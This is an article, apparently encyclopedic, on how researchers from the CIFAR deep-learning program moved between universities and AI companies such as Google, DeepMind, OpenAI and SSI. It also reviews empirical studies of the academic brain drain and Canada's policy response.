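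Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, credits him with starting DeepMind's deep learning team and leading work on the Atari system and WaveNet, in one of the two staff messages in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. WaveNet (2016) generates speech by predicting a sound wave one sample at a time, with 16,000 samples for each second of audio. Promotion announcements are bound to be generous, and both systems had many authors, including Graves. The same announcement included the news that Jeff Dean, who had led Google Brain, was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat.

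### OpenAI

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and lost his influence over it in the sale. In July 2015 he quarrelled with Larry Page over whether AI would destroy humanity, and a few weeks later he had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers to discuss a new lab. They announced it on 11 December 2015, during the NIPS conference in Montreal, as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges.

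The announcement named Sutskever as research director. Two other founding members also had ties to the program. Wojciech Zaremba was a doctoral student of Rob Fergus and LeCun at New York University, and had worked with Sutskever at Google on a network that read short computer programs and predicted their output. Durk Kingma was a doctoral student of Max Welling, a program member in Amsterdam. Kingma and Welling had devised the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and generate new examples of it. Kingma had also devised the training method Adam with Jimmy Ba, one of Hinton's students. Adam combines the scaling in RMSProp with a running average of past error signals, and it became the usual way to train large networks.

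Bengio was one of OpenAI's five advisers. He had also helped Greg Brockman, its first chief technology officer, list the best researchers in the field, and Brockman recruited from that list. Bengio stayed at his university, and within a year he was taking research money from Google.

Google and DeepMind tried to stop OpenAI's hiring. Google made Sutskever a counter-offer, and on the day of the announcement Altman warned Musk by email that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. Zaremba said afterwards that rival companies had offered him two or three times what he thought he was worth, and that this made him keener on OpenAI. Sutskever said he had turned down several times what OpenAI paid him. Google has never published its offer, so the size of the difference cannot be checked.

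OpenAI paid a lead researcher $1.9 million in 2016, according to Verizon's *Yes, AI talent is leaving universities for big business*, and the nonprofit's tax return shows that this was Sutskever. Ian Goodfellow, a former doctoral student of Bengio's who joined from Google in March of that year, received more than $800,000. Both men had already left academia, so OpenAI was mostly taking the program's students from Google rather than from universities.

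Sutskever continued his work on sequences at OpenAI. In 2011 he, James Martens and Hinton had trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in text from sources such as Wikipedia. In 2018 he and three others wrote the paper on the first GPT, which learned to predict the next word in thousands of books and then needed only a little extra training to answer questions or compare sentences. Instead of a recurrent network, GPT used a transformer, a Google design that relies on the attention method from Bengio's lab. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) calls Sutskever "the brains behind ChatGPT", which gives him too much credit. Alec Radford was the first author of the 2018 paper, and Metz and colleagues write that Dario Amodei led the work that produced GPT-3.

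### Sutskever after OpenAI

In November 2023 Sutskever, by then chief scientist, was one of the board members who tried to remove Altman as chief executive. Staff threatened to leave with Altman and investors put pressure on the board, which gave way after five days. Sutskever later apologized, and he left the company in May 2024, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

Globes describes the dispute as ideological, with Sutskever wanting slower and safer development and Altman wanting profit. Metz and colleagues report that the board members no longer trusted Altman to build AI that would benefit humanity. The second account fits better with Sutskever's October 2025 testimony, in which he confirmed writing the board a long memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Safety may still have been why Altman's honesty mattered so much to him.

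In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). The company said it would build only a safe superintelligence and sell no products before then. Gross left for Meta's new AI division a year later.

SSI has raised more than $7 billion and is valued at $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It has a little over 50 employees, so its valuation is roughly $600 million per employee. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that in July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a stake, which Globes puts at about $5 billion, and that SSI expected to have ten times its current computing power within 12 months. Much of the money will probably go back to Nvidia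 as payment for chips. Nvidia said it had seen SSI's secret research and that the company had reached significant milestones, but as an investor and supplier, Nvidia has a financial interest in a favorable assessment.

At the time of that deal SSI had published no notable model or paper. In late August Gavin Baker, one of its investors, said that a first language model would appear within days, but no release had been reported by early December. Globes relays speculation that the model can change its own weights while it reads a document. An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it loses what it has read once the conversation ends. Some of Sutskever's old colleagues had worked on the idea before. In 2016 Ba, Hinton, Volodymyr Mnih and two others published a network with "fast weights" that changed temporarily to store the recent past. That makes the rumour plausible,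 but the evidence for it comes mostly from anonymous sources.

### The program's members in 2026

Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind now co-directs the program with Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania, and Simon Kornblith of Anthropic is an associate fellow. Lillicrap and Hinton co-wrote a 2020 review of whether the brain could use something like backpropagation. Hinton lists six conference papers with Kornblith from 2019 to 2023, one of which introduced SimCLR, a method that makes two altered copies of each unlabelled photograph and trains a network to recognize that they belong together.

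CIFAR lists 30 directors, fellows and advisers, excluding early-career scholars. It gives a company affiliation for nine of them, seven of whom also have one at a university or research institute. Only Lillicrap and Kornblith are listed with a company alone, so people who work full-time in industry are still rare in the program.

The count is approximate because some entries are out of date and others omit companies. LeCun is still listed as a chief AI scientist, although he has left Meta, and Marc Bellemare's entry includes Google Brain, which has not existed under that name since 2023. CIFAR lists de Freitas at Oxford, which he left years ago for DeepMind and then Microsoft. It lists only universities for Welling and Chelsea Finn, who have each co-founded a company.

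Larochelle's entry still includes Google DeepMind, but he left in 2025 after nearly nine years at Google. In September of that year, he became scientific director of Mila, the institute that Bengio founded. Google had agreed to fund Mila when it hired Larochelle.

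## Academic brain drain: the worry, the measurements and the responses

Academic brain drain is the loss of researchers from universities to companies, which may harm teaching, research and new firms. People began to worry about it in AI almost as soon as Hinton and LeCun took their company jobs. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Bengio estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still graduate students, and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, had said a month earlier that Google employed "less than 50 percent but certainly more than 5 percent" of the leading experts in machine learning, the wider field. Both estimates come from MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014).

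### The worry

The most common fear is about teaching. Ariel Procaccia, then a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, asked in 2019 who would train the next generation if industry kept hiring the best scholars. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* reports that Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington called the hiring a tragedy of the commons. Each company gains when it hires a professor, but all of them need the students that professor would have taught.

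Critics also fear that companies will steer research. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon told Axios that a university might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social network company might study whether people who post sad things use its product longer.

The third fear is that the field will lose its independent critics. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) opens with the case of Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed from its AI ethics team in December 2020 after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that researchers' move to industry threatens curiosity-driven research and independent ethical scrutiny.

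By 2026 the labs were hiring beyond computer science. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs between May and July of that year. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku that the prospect of such a job can narrow what academics study and recommend, even if they never take one. Brad Carson, a former university president, said that academics who had moved to tech companies had sent him policy papers their employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so readers cannot check his claim. But he chairs a political group that Anthropic helps to fund, and has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

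Many professors are less worried. The professors interviewed for *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) disagreed about whether there was a brain drain. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, had seen a star student drop out for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, but saw no reason to force such students to stay. Doctoral applications to his department had risen by about 12% in a few years.

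### The 2018 dispute over dual affiliation

Facebook responded to the worry about brain drain with dual affiliation, in which professors work for the company while keeping their university posts. LeCun had worked this way since he joined, and by 2018 he was spending 80% of his time at Facebook. That year the company hired several more professors on similar terms and opened laboratories near their universities. At least a dozen AI researchers then held dual posts at Facebook.

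LeCun argued that Facebook had no interest in damaging universities, because it needed their graduates. "That would be stupid if by establishing ourselves there, we kill the pipeline," he told reporters, according to Fortune (2018). He contrasted Facebook with Uber, which had hired about 40 people from a Carnegie Mellon robotics center in 2015. He also pointed out that doctors and lawyers had long combined practice with teaching. Facebook took only one or two people from each university, he told GeekWire, and let them continue serious research there. The company was also giving the universities millions of dollars, some of it for doctoral students.

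Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, and two other computer scientists argued in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", that dual affiliation harms students and holds back research and innovation. Jitendra Malik, Recht's Berkeley colleague, had joined Facebook that year. He told Axios that he felt he had done his share for academia and that he was still advising students. He also said that Facebook's researchers chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on the company. Oren Etzioni, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, replied that a corporate lab is always accountable to the corporation. He suggested splitting the week equally, since an 80% company job leaves one day in five for the university.

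LeCun's promise not to hollow out any faculty could bind only Facebook, so it does not answer Lazowska's point about the commons. If ten companies each take two professors from a department, the department loses 20 people even though every company has kept to LeCun's rule.

### The effect on students

The best-known attempt to measure the harm to students is *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, by the finance researchers Gofman and Jin (2022). They searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. They found 211, of whom 141 left their universities completely and 70 kept a post. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Carnegie Mellon lost 16 professors, all with tenure, and Toronto lost seven. At the universities that lost someone in 2018, the departing professors accounted for almost 19%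 of all citations to the AI faculty's work.

Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 graduates who had founded AI start-ups. For each university and graduation year, they estimated an equation of this form:

ln(1 + founders) = university effect + year effect + β · (share of AI professors who left) + φ · (department's rank) + error

The university effect removes lasting advantages, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley, and the year effect removes trends that all universities share. For tenured professors who left in the six years before the students graduated, β was about −2.6. A typical increase in the share who left (one standard deviation) was 0.02, which lowers the left side by about 0.05. Gofman and Jin read this as 5% fewer founders. After a typical increase in tenured departures four to six years before graduation, the students' start-ups also each raised about 20%, or $1.66 million,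 less early funding.

These effects are based on small numbers, because the average university produced only 0.67 AI founders a year. The estimate has also changed since the first draft of the study, which found a 13% fall in founders (Metz, 2019). Gofman and Jin (2024) published the final version in the *Journal of Finance*.

Researchers cannot remove professors at random, so to show causation they have to rule out other explanations. Graduates of the affected universities did not found fewer start-ups in other areas of information technology, as they should have if the university or its city had been in decline. Besides, 87% of AI founders set up in a different city from their university anyway. Gofman and Jin also found no fall in the number of winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships enrolling at the affected universities, which suggests that the best students had not started to avoid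 them. The effect was strongest when the departing professors worked on deep learning or came from a top-ten department, which suggests that students were missing specialized knowledge.

Professors might also have taken their best students with them. Gofman and Jin think this unlikely, because departures four to six years before graduation had the largest effect, and they assume that most of the affected students had not yet enrolled when the professors left. That assumption is reasonable for master's students, but doctoral students may already have been in their first or second year.

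The bigger limitation is that the study counts a graduate who takes a job at Google as a loss, just like one who leaves the field. Joshua Graff Zivin, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, told Metz that students who do not found companies may still work in AI in other ways. In response to the study, Google said that it had given more than $250 million to academic research since 2005 and that many professors went back to their universities.

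In a follow-up finding that bears directly on LeCun's argument, Gofman (2021) reported in *The AI brain drain*, an article for his business school, that part-time departures did more harm than complete ones. He thought this was because a professor with two jobs was distracted from teaching and the university could not hire a full-time replacement. When a university replaced a departed professor with someone of similar standing, he found no measurable effect on start-ups.

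This supports Recht less strongly than it first appears to, because Gofman also noted that the most prominent professors were the most likely to keep a university post. A partial departure therefore often meant that students lost a prominent professor's attention. Losing most of LeCun's time may matter more than losing all of an average professor's. The article gives no figures for the comparison, and the main text of the 2022 manuscript does not include it.

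### Pay, and who leaves

Gofman and Jin had to find departures by hand. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) instead matched employers' records held by the US Census Bureau to people who had published papers. It followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

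The pay gap grew mostly at the top. The best-paid 1% in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The best-paid 1% in universities earned $301,000 in 2001 and $392,000 in 2021. The gap widened from $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year, and the true gap is probably larger because the records leave out unexercised stock options. The data also end before the bidding for researchers that followed ChatGPT's release, when Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

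The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, all the growth in moves by this younger group was to companies that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later, which weakens Google's point that professors return.

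These rates can include doctoral students as well as professors, because Akcigit and colleagues count anyone as a researcher after a first paper. A student who publishes, graduates and joins a company can therefore appear as someone leaving academia. Universities have always trained people for industry, but the share of new AI doctorates taking private-sector jobs rose from 20% two decades earlier to 70% in 2023, according to the MIT figures that Sternlicht cites.

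Other studies also found that companies hire successful researchers. Jurowetzki and colleagues used the affiliations on papers to track when researchers moved to industry, and estimated how their characteristics affected their chance of leaving each year. Those who worked on deep learning or whose papers had more impact were more likely to go. In a follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move. Sanders and Schneier cite its finding that top-cited researchers five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave the next year than others. Those others were ten-year veterans with average citations, so the figure compares two very different groups.

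### The effect on research

Researchers who leave for industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from a university to a company with people who moved between universities, because both groups had chosen to change jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish in a given year. They wrote about 65% fewer papers than the comparison group and obtained about 530% more patents. The increase in patents is so large partly because academics patent so little, and the chance of getting any patent rose by only 6 percentage points. Their earnings rose by 63% relative to people who changed universities.

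Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer science researchers and found a large shift to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. They used acceptance decisions at a leading AI conference to compare accepted authors with similar people. They estimate that the moves deprived the public of about 1,000 AI papers a year, and about 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

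The evidence on quality is more mixed. In their 2021 paper, Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each researcher who moved with one who stayed, by field, publications, citations and gender, and assigned the one who stayed an imaginary moving date. The movers' citations rose at first, then declined as they spent longer in industry. The 2025 follow-up covered 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers and found that their work became less cited, less novel and less disruptive, according to the literature review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). Both studies rely on published work, so they leave out any unpublished research done for companies.

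*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) found results much more favourable to companies. At top AI conferences, papers with a company's involvement received 115 citations on average, while other papers received 38. Most of that gap exists because companies hire strong researchers. To remove this effect, Yue studied 3,965 people who worked at a university and a company at the same time, and compared the papers each wrote with their company team to those they wrote with their university team. The company papers still received between 12% and 44% more citations, after adjusting for the field. They were also 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%.

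Yue argues that a company limits a researcher's choice of projects but provides data, computers and engineers to carry them out. When a project interests both the company and scientists, the researcher gets these resources while giving up little freedom. His example is Hinton's 2015 work at Google on distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea nearly ten years earlier, but Google's speech and image collections let Hinton's team show that it worked for large neural networks. Google had a practical use for it, since smaller networks can run on phones.

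The same data support the critics on one point, because company involvement moved people towards engineering and language processing and away from problems in medicine, biochemistry and physics. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because a paper may attract attention just for having Google's name on it, and a researcher may take the most promising ideas to the company team.

Yue's and Jurowetzki's findings conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the two studies make different comparisons. Yue compares papers that the same people wrote while they still had a university post. Jurowetzki and colleagues compare people who moved with people who did not, and follow them over time. A company could improve the papers that a part-time professor writes there while its full-time staff gradually do less open science. Akcigit and colleagues also found that output fell, and 44% more citations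 per paper would not make up for 65% fewer papers.

The findings conflict on dual affiliation, which Yue linked to better-cited papers and Gofman to fewer student start-ups. Both findings can be true, because Yue did not measure teaching and Gofman did not measure the professors' research at their companies. Gofman's result should matter more to a university, whose first job is to teach, but it is less well documented than Yue's.

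### Canada's response

Canada had particular reason to worry, since American companies had hired so many of the program's members and students. In 2017 the federal government gave CIFAR $125 million to run the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs* (Mann, 2018) reports that Elissa Strome, the strategy's director, said its planners had feared losing a critical mass of researchers. The strategy set aside $86.5 million for recruiting and keeping people, and supported three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

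CIFAR named the first 29 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs in December 2018 and planned to appoint 50. The 29 shared $30 million, or about $1 million each, for students' pay, equipment and a personal stipend. Half were taking their first faculty jobs in Canada, so the money attracted researchers as well as helped to keep them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had moved from MIT to Toronto, said the political climate had influenced her choice, and others praised the government's support for basic research.

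A chair could never match top industry pay, but it offered time, students and freedom. Sanders and Schneier recommend a similar approach, in which universities raise pay for students and postdocs, limit it for star researchers, and compete on intellectual freedom. They cite research suggesting that companies can hire scientists for about 20% less if they let them publish. That is encouraging for universities, but 20% is small compared with a pay gap of $1.5 million.

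Canada let the companies fund research and open laboratories. In September 2017 Facebook promised CIFAR US$2.625 million over five years for the program and a chair at Mila, according to Computer Graphics World's *Facebook Announces Major AI Commitment to CIFAR* (2017). The pledge, part of $7 million in AI support for Canadian institutions, came to US$525,000 a year, close to the program's early budget. Facebook also opened a laboratory in Montreal under Joelle Pineau, a senior fellow of the program who taught at McGill. Pascal Vincent of the Université de Montréal, an associate fellow, joined her.

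LeCun was then co-directing the program with Bengio while working for Facebook, so the company was paying for a network that one of its senior scientists helped to run. CIFAR presented the funding as recognition of Canadian research. A critic of corporate influence could reasonably have asked who would refuse a request from Facebook, even if the company never made one.

It is hard to establish whether the strategy has kept people in Canada. Akcigit and colleagues cover only the United States, and Gofman and Jin's data end in 2018, too early to test the strategy. Recent cases are mixed. Hugo Larochelle left Google and returned to Mila in 2025. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, said in July 2026, minutes after winning the top award in his field, that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. He is on leave from the university, so he may return.

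### Bengio

Bengio kept his university post when Hinton and LeCun took company jobs. "I just didn't think earning 10 times more will make me happier," he told MIT Technology Review in 2014. He valued choosing his own topics and pursuing very long-term goals. Staying also let him train more of the people companies wanted. Companies had begun to send him grants as they ran short of people to hire, and he planned to increase his graduate students from four to 15 that year.

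However, Bengio also co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI software. The American company ServiceNow agreed to buy it in November 2020. Under Gofman and Jin's definition, a professor who adds a company affiliation has partly left academia, so Bengio could count towards the brain drain. He differed from LeCun mainly in how he divided his time and in who set his research agenda.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems safe by design. It lets him do research outside both the university and the big companies, with no products to sell, though it has to recruit from the same small pool of researchers.
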